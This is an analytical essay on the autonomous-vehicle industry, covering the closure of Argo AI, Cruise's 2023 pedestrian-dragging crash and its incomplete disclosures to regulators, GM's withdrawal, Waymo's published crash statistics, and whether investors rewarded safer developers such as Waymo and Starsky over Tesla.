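Argo reported 12 crashes of cars with automated systems between July 2021 and June 2022, according to *Argo AI Moves to Reassure Public on Driverless Tech* (Hope, 2022). The count is weak evidence of how dangerous the cars were. Federal rules required companies to report any crash that caused injury or property damage if the automated system had been on in the 30 seconds before it. By mid-May 2022, 25 companies had reported 130 crashes, 108 of them with no reported injuries, according to the *Summary Report* (2022) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo had reported 62 and Cruise 23, as CBS News noted, which makes Argo's total unremarkable. But the regulator did not collect mileage or fleet sizes, so nobody can turn these totals into crash rates.

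In January 2018, a truck apparently ran a red light in Pittsburgh and hit an Argo car carrying four people, two of whom went to the hospital. Early reports blamed human error, according to The Verge.

When Argo's 2021 launch date became unrealistic, Ford moved it to 2022, and Argo went on testing with two trained people in each car, a safeguard that ATG had given up in 2017. Salesky called the new date "reasonable" but told the Los Angeles Times that a driverless service is "ready when it's ready." He also thought deploying too fast could set back the whole industry if the public came to see the technology as unsafe. Argo kept safety drivers in its cars when it began carrying Lyft passengers in Miami Beach in 2021.

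Argo took those drivers out of some cars in May 2022. *Argo AI to Run Driverless Robotaxis in Austin and Miami* (Hope, 2022) reports that these cars ran only in daylight during business hours and carried employees, who hailed them through a test app. Claims Journal (2022) reported that the company gave no date for a commercial driverless service. Before the tests, the German certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed Argo's hazard analysis and safety concept and visited its test track. A year earlier, it had assessed how Argo selected, trained and supervised test drivers. In August, less than three months before the closure, Argo AI (2022) announced a council of outside safety advisers.

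None of this suggests that Argo cut safety to meet a date, but there is less evidence about Argo than about ATG. The account of the TÜV SÜD review comes from a press release by Argo AI (2022), and Argo itself had approached the reviewer. ATG also looked more careful before the Tempe crash than after federal investigators had examined its records and interviewed its staff. Argo never had a crash that prompted such an inquiry.

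Argo's need for money may have affected when it ran its driverless tests, or at least how heavily it publicized them. The company needed new investors in 2022, and a milestone could help attract them. Its press release described Argo as the "first to go driverless in two major American cities" and discussed its commercial prospects at length. No published evidence shows that Argo lowered its standards to run the tests.

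### Technology, interest rates or strategy

Ford's executives said repeatedly that the technology was harder than they had expected. Field called a robotaxi for dense cities "harder than putting a man on the moon," and told the Associated Press that self-driving cars needed a breakthrough and then further advances before companies could deploy them widely. The missed launch dates support him. But technical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because other companies faced it and kept going. CBS News reported that GM was increasing its investment in Cruise that same week and expected $1 billion in revenue from it in 2025, although GM made a similar decision two years after Ford did.

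Volkswagen also kept pursuing Level 4, but no longer with Argo. Its finance chief, Arno Antlitz, said in Volkswagen's *Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022) that its commercial-vehicle division would develop a self-driving system with a different partner. Volkswagen kept its goal of starting a self-driving service by 2025 in Hamburg, where it already ran vans under the Moia brand. In 2026, it was seeking outside investors for Moia.

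Argo's system may have been worse than its competitors'. Farley said the decision had less to do with whether Ford was ahead or behind than with the other factors he listed. Outsiders had no good way to compare the systems because public measures of self-driving performance were poor.

A second difficulty was commercial. Niedermeyer, a commentator on the car industry, argued in Streetsblog USA that Level 4 might not make financial sense for carmakers even if it was technically achievable. The test vehicles carried sensors that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they worked only in limited settings. They might suit a company that runs a fleet all day, but Ford and Volkswagen make most of their money selling cars to people who want to drive them anywhere.

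Rising interest rates probably mattered too, mainly because they made outside money harder to find. The head of Ford's lending arm said on the October call that rates "had risen rapidly." When rates rise, investors can earn more from safe assets, so they will pay less for profits that are many years away. An investor who wants a return of 3% a year would pay about $740 million today for a profit of $1 billion in ten years, while one who wants 8% would pay only about $460 million. Argo was offering profits that were both distant and uncertain.

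Share prices fit this explanation. Aurora's shares fell by about 80% in 2022, and Intel listed its Mobileye driving-technology business at less than half of the $50 billion it had reportedly hoped for, according to Naughton and Raymunt. But investors were also losing faith in robotaxis at the time, and the prices do not show how much each cause contributed to the fall.

Farley acknowledged that public funding had become much harder to get, but called this "one of maybe ten factors." Ford's results statement gave it more prominence. In the version carried by DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems*, the failed search for investors comes directly before the write-down. Both accounts can be true, because Ford could afford to keep funding Argo, alone or with Volkswagen, but had expected others to share the cost, and without them the project became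 a worse investment.

The best-supported explanation is that Ford's priorities changed. Farley had reorganized the company into separate electric, combustion-engine and commercial businesses, and was spending heavily on new electric models and battery plants. Covering Companies' *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric vehicle goals* (2022) described the closure as a way to concentrate resources on electric cars. Lienert and White saw it as one of the hard choices carmakers faced because of the cost of electric vehicles. Ford had the cash to continue, and GM continued under the same interest rates, so neither a shortage of money nor market conditions forced the closure.

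The executives who had made the joint deal, Jim Hackett at Ford and Herbert Diess at Volkswagen, had also been replaced. On the Volkswagen call, an analyst reminded Diess's successor, Oliver Blume, that Diess had appeared with Salesky at a company presentation in September 2021. Blume, who had been in the job for only a few weeks, said that Volkswagen had tried several approaches while the technology was unclear and that it was now time to focus, because "focus also means speed." New executives can abandon a project more easily than those who once promoted it, though the slow progress of self-driving cars gave the new leaders of both companies good reasons to do so.

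### Two owners and one decision

Ford and Volkswagen together held about 78% of Argo. Naughton and Raymunt cited people familiar with the matter who said Ford's decision to leave led Volkswagen to leave too, though Volkswagen presented the withdrawal as its own choice. Either way, once one of them stopped paying, the other would have faced a far larger bill for a business that was years from making a profit. Each therefore depended partly on the other to stay, which made having two rich backers less safe than it had looked.

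Argo's founders had seats on the board and could run the engineering as they saw fit, but this independence did not help because the company had no income large enough to support its more than 2,000 employees. A successful share sale in 2021 might have given Argo its own money to keep operating. But it would also have exposed the company to public shareholders just as the market for such companies was collapsing, so it might only have delayed the closure.

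Argo had a better safety record than ATG, but that did not make it easier to finance. ATG raised $1 billion the year after its fatal crash, while Argo could not find an investor in 2022. Avoiding a serious accident was therefore not enough to keep a company funded. The comparison does not show that investors were indifferent to safety, because the two companies sought money in very different markets.

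Ford also saw less danger in coming second than Travis Kalanick had at Uber. Farley said that fully self-driving cars were a long way off and that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves." If Ford could buy the technology later, it had little reason to rush Argo's cars onto the road or to keep paying for them.

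## How did Cruise lose its permits and then its funding?

When Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022, GM was still increasing its investment in Cruise. A year later, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. GM kept funding Cruise until December 2024, and gave cost and competition, not the accident, as its reasons for stopping.

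Most of the public evidence about the accident comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with the CPUC. A technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent is attached to the report.

### A missed launch and a larger promise

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and gave investors a 2019 launch date, which soon looked doubtful. In 2018, The Information reported that Cruise's cars frequently swerved and hesitated, and that the remaining problems could take a decade to solve, citing internal data and people who knew the program. The Information later described a demonstration ride for Takahiro Hachigo, the head of Honda, which had invested in Cruise. About 20 minutes in, the software shut off while the car was moving. The backup driver took control, and a second car finished the ride.

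Investors valued Cruise more highly even after it missed the date. A funding round in 2019 valued the company at $19 billion, and another in January 2021 valued it at about $30 billion. That October, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. At an average fare of $20, this would take nearly seven million rides a day, or more than 340,000 cars each giving 20 rides a day. Cruise had 950 cars when it recalled its fleet in November 2023.

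Cruise began giving driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022, at first only at night. It then obtained permits for Phoenix, started work in Austin and explored Nashville, Japan and Dubai. In its annual report for 2022, GM wrote that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible," but that safety would remain "the gating metric," the measure that determined when it could expand.

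Cruise's cars were already causing trouble in San Francisco. In January 2023, as city officials protested to the state about driverless cars, Fortune (2023) quoted a resident who said six Cruise cars had stood at an intersection for 20 minutes and stopped all traffic. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes dozens of complaints from emergency crews about blocked roads and disrupted rescue scenes. In August 2023, the CPUC nevertheless gave Cruise and Waymo broader permission to charge for rides. A week later, a Cruise car with a green light failed to yield to a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, and the collision hurt the robotaxi's passenger. The DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet, but the company kept planning launches in Los Angeles and other cities.

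Koopman thinks these incidents were ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early, and he suspects it did so for business and publicity reasons. He cites no internal evidence of this motive, but it is plausible because safety drivers cost money.

Cruise also knew that its cars had difficulty detecting children, which outsiders could not see until The Intercept published details from internal documents in November 2023. In one test, the software recognized a child-sized dummy but the car still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. Cruise replied that it had estimated the risk at one potential collision with a child every 300 million miles, that it had since reduced this risk, and that its cars had never hit a child on the road. But the fleet had driven only a little over five million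 miles, too few for a clean record to confirm such a low estimate, so the public had to rely on Cruise's own calculations.

### The collision on October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco, with the Cruise car in the right lane. Both started moving when the light turned green. A pedestrian then began crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used the timings in the two reports to work out what happened next.

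| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | About 15 | She stops in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
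| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise software orders the car to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her; the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops after its front wheel has run over her |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Slowing | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet farther on |

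The police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. Exponent concluded that a reasonable person driving the Cruise car would probably have hit the pedestrian too. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. People typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and a driver would then have needed more than a second to brake.

A computer can react faster. Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had begun braking the instant she landed in its lane. That would have given the software no time to recognize her, and Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable. But the software took about half a second, and by then braking could slow the car by only 0.5 mph before the impact.

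More caution earlier would have made a greater difference. While the pedestrian was crossing in front of it, the Cruise car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that the car apparently broke a California rule that drivers must slow down or take other care when approaching someone in a crosswalk.

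The software also predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that could lead to a collision. It did not account for what would happen if they collided, and the Cruise car kept going at about 18 mph after the Nissan hit her in the next lane. Exponent suggested in its summary that the Cruise car might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the last moment at which braking would have kept the Cruise car from hitting her.

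The dragging was a separate failure, which the Nissan's driver did not cause. Just before the impact, the Cruise car's laser scanners could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software had not tracked her reliably and wrongly placed her at the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but a mapping error kept the software from recognizing it as a suitable place to stop, so the car set off again after about a twentieth of a second.

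One side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped only because the resistance of her body made its wheels turn unevenly, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging her. If Cruise had programmed the car to wait for them after a collision, they could have told it to stay where it was.

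Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars move so promptly because it was criticized when they blocked traffic. If so, pressure to avoid blocking traffic made the cars more dangerous after a collision. He offers this only as a possibility, since the published parts of the investigation give only a general aim for the design, which was to reach a safe stopping place. The evidence is stronger for his claim that a safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging. Even Exponent, which Cruise was paying, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

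### What Cruise told regulators and the press

Cruise's managers spent the first few hours defending the company. Early news reports blamed its car and did not mention the Nissan. "We are under siege," a government affairs executive wrote to a colleague. Staff drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. According to Quinn Emanuel, the people who drafted it did not yet know otherwise. A contractor at the scene had seen a trail of blood along the car's path and taken photographs, but Cruise's leaders did not learn of this that night.

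At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, an engineering director told a channel of 77 employees that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where staff discussed the dragging. Senior leaders discussed it again 45 minutes later, considered correcting the company's public statement, and decided against it. One employee described them as inclined not to share more "unless we're backed into a corner." Communications staff kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon, and outlets including ABC News published it.

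Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. An employee played the video over a home internet connection, so what each audience learned depended partly on how well that connection worked.

| Audience | What happened on October 3 | How it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Cruise showed a clip that left out the dragging | Forbes reported a city politician's account on October 6 |
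| NHTSA | The video froze, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | From the full video, which Cruise sent that afternoon |
| California DMV | Cruise says it played the full video, with glitches; the DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped | From another government agency; Cruise uploaded the full video on October 13 |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly, and Cruise answered questions about the car's movement | By watching the video |
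| CPUC | Cruise did not mention the dragging by phone; the two sides disagree about whether it offered to show the video | Cruise supplied the full video on October 19 |

There is a reasonable case that Cruise was incompetent rather than deliberately deceptive. It sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after their meeting and confirmed to city officials that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. A company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do either. Quinn Emanuel relied partly on these facts when it concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

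But Cruise's staff knew what they were leaving out. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly." On the morning of the meeting, NHTSA had asked by email how the car moved before and after the impact, and whether Cruise's system or remote staff could tell that someone was under it. Despite that email, one executive later defended the company by saying that NHTSA could have asked questions.

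The company also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing, including what happened afterward. It left the dragging out of both the report it filed that afternoon and an update a week later, and added it in November after GM urged it to. Some employees told the law firm they had heard secondhand that a colleague was relieved and said something like "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

Cruise had a business reason to hope that the subject would not come up. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on October 3 for a meeting, arranged before the accident, about expanding the San Francisco fleet. He offered to postpone, but Cruise kept the appointment. On October 23, the day before the suspension, a Cruise executive was still trying to find out why the DMV had not responded to the expansion request. No published document shows that anyone kept quiet to protect this request, so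 that motive is only an inference.

Cruise kept its driverless cars running for the next three weeks. On the afternoon of October 3, its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, and Gil West, its chief operating officer, decided against a shutdown because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case," meaning a very rare situation.

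It was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. But the executives could infer little from that record about what another car would do with a person underneath it, and they now knew that the software could make a serious mistake in that situation. They could have stopped the fleet, or had the cars programmed to stay put after any collision, while the engineers worked on a better solution. Koopman argues that a pause would also have given Cruise more credibility with its regulators.

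### The limits of a report that Cruise paid for

The law firm Quinn Emanuel had both Cruise and GM as clients. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview any of the regulators who accused Cruise of withholding information. Several contractors who had been at the scene declined to talk or did not respond, some of them after losing their jobs. A search of the presenter's computer did not establish which video the DMV had seen.

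The law firm described Cruise's internal conversations at length. But as the legal scholar Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, it wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about GM's dealings with Cruise. Readers therefore cannot tell whether GM had been pushing Cruise to expand. GM appears mainly as the owner that urged fuller disclosure to NHTSA, which may be accurate but also flatters a client of the firm.

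Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent examined Cruise's wider safety practices. Their findings explain why the car dragged someone, but not why Cruise had judged it ready to drive without a safety driver. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted.

Koopman recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible, while accepting their basic facts. That seems right, because many of those facts embarrass the company. The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Its conclusion about intent deserves less trust, since it depends heavily on what employees said about their own motives. Ten months after the law firm completed its report, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

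The engineer Luu, who summarized the report, thinks the behavior it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of them. If he is right, Cruise's staff may have been following the habits of an industry in which companies seldom volunteer bad news. The need to expand would then have made those habits more tempting without creating them.

### Suspension and penalties

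The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. It said that the cars might respond dangerously to other accidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose that its car moved again after the collision. Koopman believes that officials feeling deceived mattered more than the accident itself. The three-week delay between the collision and the suspension supports his view, although officials also needed time to understand what the car had done.

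Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. On October 27, it told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere. In November, it recalled its 950 cars for a software change that would have kept the car still after it hit the pedestrian. Vogt resigned that month. On December 14, Cruise announced that it was cutting 24% of its staff. By late January, 11 employees with some role in the regulatory briefings had left.

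The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. Koopman cites reports that her settlement was worth between $8 million and $12 million. Fortune (2024) reported that the state could fine Cruise $1.5 million for leaving out details of the accident, and that the company had offered $75,000. The CPUC settled for $112,500 in June 2024. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty in September for the incomplete crash reports. When Cruise made its admission to prosecutors in November, it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and they agreed to defer prosecution.

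These sums were tiny for a company that lost about $3.5 billion in 2023, or nearly $10 million a day. The three government penalties together equaled about five hours of losses, and adding the highest estimate of the settlement brought the total to about a day and a half. Losing the permits was a far heavier punishment, because Cruise had to keep paying its engineers without being able to run the service that was supposed to bring in money. It never resumed carrying paying passengers in driverless cars.

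### Why GM stopped paying

On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business. By then, GM had spent an estimated $10 billion on Cruise since buying it, according to IoT World Today's *GM to Save $1B Annually by Pulling Plug on Self-Driving Taxis*. GM (2025) recorded a further $0.5 billion in charges for the decision to stop.

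S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* reported that GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. This was much less than Cruise lost in 2023, probably because Cruise had already shrunk and GM planned to keep some of its engineers. Those engineers would work on driver assistance, including Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system that GM already offered on more than 20 models. Fortune (2025) reported that GM expected about $2 billion a year in revenue from Super Cruise within five years. GM had once hoped to earn about $50 billion a year from robotaxis by about the same date.

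Ford had made the same choice when it gave up on Argo, which had no comparable accident. After GM's decision, Tesla was the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). This suggests that carmakers found the business hard to justify whether or not their cars had hurt anyone. GM also kept funding Cruise for fourteen months after the accident. If the injury or the scandal had been enough to end GM's support, it could have withdrawn in late 2023, when the permits were gone and Vogt had resigned.

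Still, GM's reasons were connected to what happened in October 2023. Expansion would take longer because Cruise first had to regain permits and rebuild trust. Competition was also tougher, partly because Cruise had been out of the market for more than a year. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* noted that Waymo was expanding into more cities as GM pulled out, and that Tesla planned to start its own service in 2026.

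Safety and cost are also hard to separate. The Autopian suggested that GM gave up on Cruise once it realized that the cars were less safe than expected and that reaching the expected level would take more money. On this view, the accident mattered because it changed GM's estimate of the remaining work. A driverless car that could not detect that it was dragging someone needed more development than was assumed in a plan for $50 billion in revenue.

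Most likely, GM stopped funding Cruise because a robotaxi business cost too much to build, and Cruise's handling of the accident made that happen sooner. The accident alone might have led to a recall and a shorter suspension. Because Cruise withheld the worst part of it, the company lost regulators' trust, its leaders and a year of progress when it was already one of GM's most expensive projects. GM might well have quit eventually anyway, as Ford did, but probably not as soon as December 2024.

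## Did investors reward the safer companies?

If investors and customers leave careless companies, developers have a financial reason to resist pressure to deploy. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that careless self-driving car companies did lose this support. Its best example is Waymo, which has a strong safety record and has raised more money than any surviving rival. But Starsky Robotics prioritized safety and ran out of money, while Tesla kept its investors through years of broken promises. Waymo also had a parent company that could afford to wait, which may explain both its safety and its survival.

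### The case that carelessness is expensive

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe Waymo as conservative about deployment, Cruise and Tesla as more aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit as "notoriously lax." They write that "market success has been strongly correlated with safety" and think the link is causal. They argue that Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its license, and that poor safety contributed to Uber's failure too. They leave Tesla's case open.

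Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that markets alone protect the public. In the early steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, companies competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the losses from accidents and customers could not judge the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation ends such races by making companies pay for the harm they cause. They also say harm is much harder to trace to one company's product in social media than in transport, where the public usually knows which company's car was in a crash.

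The paper gives regulation only a "small but helpful role" in the self-driving industry, which is hard to reconcile with its clearest example, Cruise. California, not GM, took Cruise's cars off the road, and GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year afterward. The case is good evidence that a safety failure is expensive when a regulator can stop the business, but much weaker evidence that investors would have punished Cruise on their own.

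John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, puts less weight on regulators. He is the source of The Autopian's suggestion that GM balked at the cost of making Cruise's cars safer, and he attributes that cost to the low safety targets Cruise set in its race to commercialize. At least one former Cruise executive agrees. Krafcik is not neutral, since he ran Cruise's main competitor, but his account is plausible because a company that builds its software and business plan around a low standard may have to redo much of the work to meet a higher one.

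Some investors distinguished Cruise from its rivals. Weeks after Cruise lost its permits, Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023) reported that other companies generally blamed Cruise for expanding before its technology was ready. One of those companies, the shuttle company May Mobility, had just raised $105 million.

That counts against an older worry in the industry. In 2018, the president of the self-driving company nuTonomy urged developers not to compete on safety because any crash would hurt them all, as Templeton discussed in *Nutonomy President says "let's not compete on safety"*. If a crash damages every company, the careless one bears only part of the harm and its careful rivals bear the rest. May Mobility's funding suggests that the damage from Cruise's accident was limited, but one deal can't prove this, and investors may have agreed to it before October.

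### How safe is Waymo?

In late 2023, when Waymo had been working on self-driving cars for 14 years, Axios described it as gradually expanding in Los Angeles and still testing with safety drivers in Austin. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, according to Waymo's published safety data. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

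| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences Waymo reports. The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, probably because even a car that drives safely can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

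Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the about 32% that people don't report to the police. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which may make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

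The 95% figure is imprecise because it rests on only three serious crashes. If chance alone caused the variation, three crashes would be consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. Human drivers would be expected to have 58, so the reduction could be between 85% and 99%, which is a very large improvement even at the low end.

The comparison has other limits. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few freeway miles. It does not adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also has no separate result for deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, which would be only about three over Waymo's whole distance, too few for a reliable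 comparison.

The average human driver is also an easy standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. Limiting the comparison to newer cars made little difference to the result, but the study did not separate sober and attentive drivers from the rest.

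Waymo benefits from these findings, but it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, so its claims are easier to check than Cruise's estimate of how often its cars might hit a child. The transport writer David Zipper was still unconvinced in January 2026, answering "We Don't Know" in Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). His doubt is reasonable for deaths and freeway driving, but the evidence now strongly favors Waymo for injuries on city streets.

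The evidence for Waymo's safety was much weaker when investors and parent companies were deciding whom to back. Fortune (2024) wrote that Waymo had avoided the accidents that derailed its rivals through "superior safeguards or mere luck," and at that time luck was a serious possibility. One of Waymo's early peer-reviewed comparisons covered just 7.1 million miles. At the human rate in Waymo's current data, 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would have had about 1.5 serious crashes over that distance, with about a 22% chance of having none. A clean record over so few miles could not show that a company was safer than human drivers, let alone safer than another company.

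### Did the money follow the record?

Investors seem to have valued Waymo and Cruise about equally before Cruise's accident. Waymo's first outside funding round, in 2020, reportedly valued it at about $30 billion, roughly the same as Cruise's valuation in January 2021.

Waymo is now worth far more. In February 2026, it raised $16 billion from Alphabet and outside investors at a valuation of $126 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In December, it was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion (Fóri, 2026, *Alphabet*). The Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) reported that the investment firms Blackstone and Sequoia might lead a purchase of about $500 million, though talks were at an early stage. The price had risen even though California had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways over several safety incidents.

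Safety probably helped Waymo reach these valuations, because a company that loses its permits cannot grow. But investors may have been paying mainly for the growth. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, to 15 million, and by February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 a week. Cruise and Argo had closed, which left investors with few other ways to invest in an established American robotaxi service. The rise in Waymo's valuation cannot show how much investors valued safety, growth and the lack of alternatives separately.

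Safety has not made Waymo profitable either, as far as outsiders can tell. Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets, which also includes an internet business and other projects. Hong reports that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion. The loss was about $22 million a day, more than twice what Cruise was losing in 2023. If Waymo accounted for the whole loss and paid for it in cash, the $16 billion it raised in February would last just under two years.

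### Starsky's invisible safety work

Starsky Robotics had a more modest plan than most of its competitors. Its software would drive a truck along the highway with no one aboard while a person in a control room watched through video cameras. That person would steer the truck remotely for the last few miles of a delivery, so Starsky did not need software that could handle city streets.

Starsky spent almost two years on safety engineering, according to SlashGear. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, described the results in "The End of Starsky Robotics," an essay that FreightWaves quotes at length. In December 2018, Starsky published a highly technical account of its approach to safety and pitched it to a reporter, who wrote mostly about the remote driving. The next month, Seltz-Axmacher met with his heads of safety and public relations to discuss how to make safety exciting enough for the press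 to cover, but they never found a way.

Investors were harder to persuade than reporters. Starsky had sent a truck down a public highway with nobody in it, and Seltz-Axmacher put the chance of a fatal accident on that run at one in a million. But "investors expect founders to lie to them," he wrote, and these investors could not check his number. Rivals whose trucks could sometimes change lanes or drive on surface streets by themselves impressed them more. He thought making such a feature reliable took 10 to 1,000 times as much work as getting it to work sometimes, with nearly all of the extra work invisible in a demonstration.

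Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will offer the same price for both, so the seller of the good car gets less than it is worth. Similarly, investors who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will not pay extra for care. The careful company still has to pay for its safety work, and may end up with fewer new features.

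The funding totals fit his account. Starsky raised $20.3 million in three years, while the self-driving truck companies TuSimple and Plus.ai had raised about $298 million and $200 million. But he also said that investors disliked Starsky's plan to operate the trucks itself, and preferred a smaller business with a 90% profit margin to a larger one with a 50% margin. He added that disappointing share sales by Uber and Lyft, and WeWork's failed attempt at one, had put investors off technology companies. Crowe quotes him blaming timing "more than anything else."

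No outsider established that Starsky was safer than its rivals, so its failure does not prove that investors turned down a safer company. It does show how safety work can go unrewarded. Seltz-Axmacher's account is believable on this point, even if he exaggerated its role in Starsky's closure, because outsiders had no good public measure of safety in 2019. Waymo's safety figures now persuade people because they come from hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, but a startup needs funding before it can collect that much evidence.

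### Tesla's broken promises

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

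Musk's missed dates for robotaxis did not drive investors away from Tesla. Within a month of the 2019 promise, Tesla raised more than $2 billion by selling shares and bonds. Its market value rose from less than $50 billion that spring to more than $1 trillion in October 2021. Much of that rise had nothing to do with robotaxis, since Tesla's car sales more than doubled between 2019 and 2021.

Missing a robotaxi date was the right decision if Tesla's cars were not ready. The complaint about Tesla's safety concerns the Level 2 system it sold in the meantime, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have often accused the company of using its customers as beta testers. Those customers were paying for the system, so Tesla could keep missing robotaxi dates without running out of cash.

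Tesla has also bet on cheaper sensors. It relies on cameras alone, whereas Waymo combines cameras with radar and laser scanners. Waymo's Thirumalai argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot make up for sensors that miss something. Waymo found that its models could see far better with all three types of sensor than with any removed. This is a rival's opinion of Tesla's design, and it does not establish how often Tesla's cars crash.

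Public crash reports could help investors judge which companies are safer, but the reports exist only because the government requires them. According to The Autopian, Tesla badly wants the Trump administration to waive safety reporting standards for self-driving vehicles. If companies can withhold this data, investors who want to reward the safer ones will find it harder to do so.

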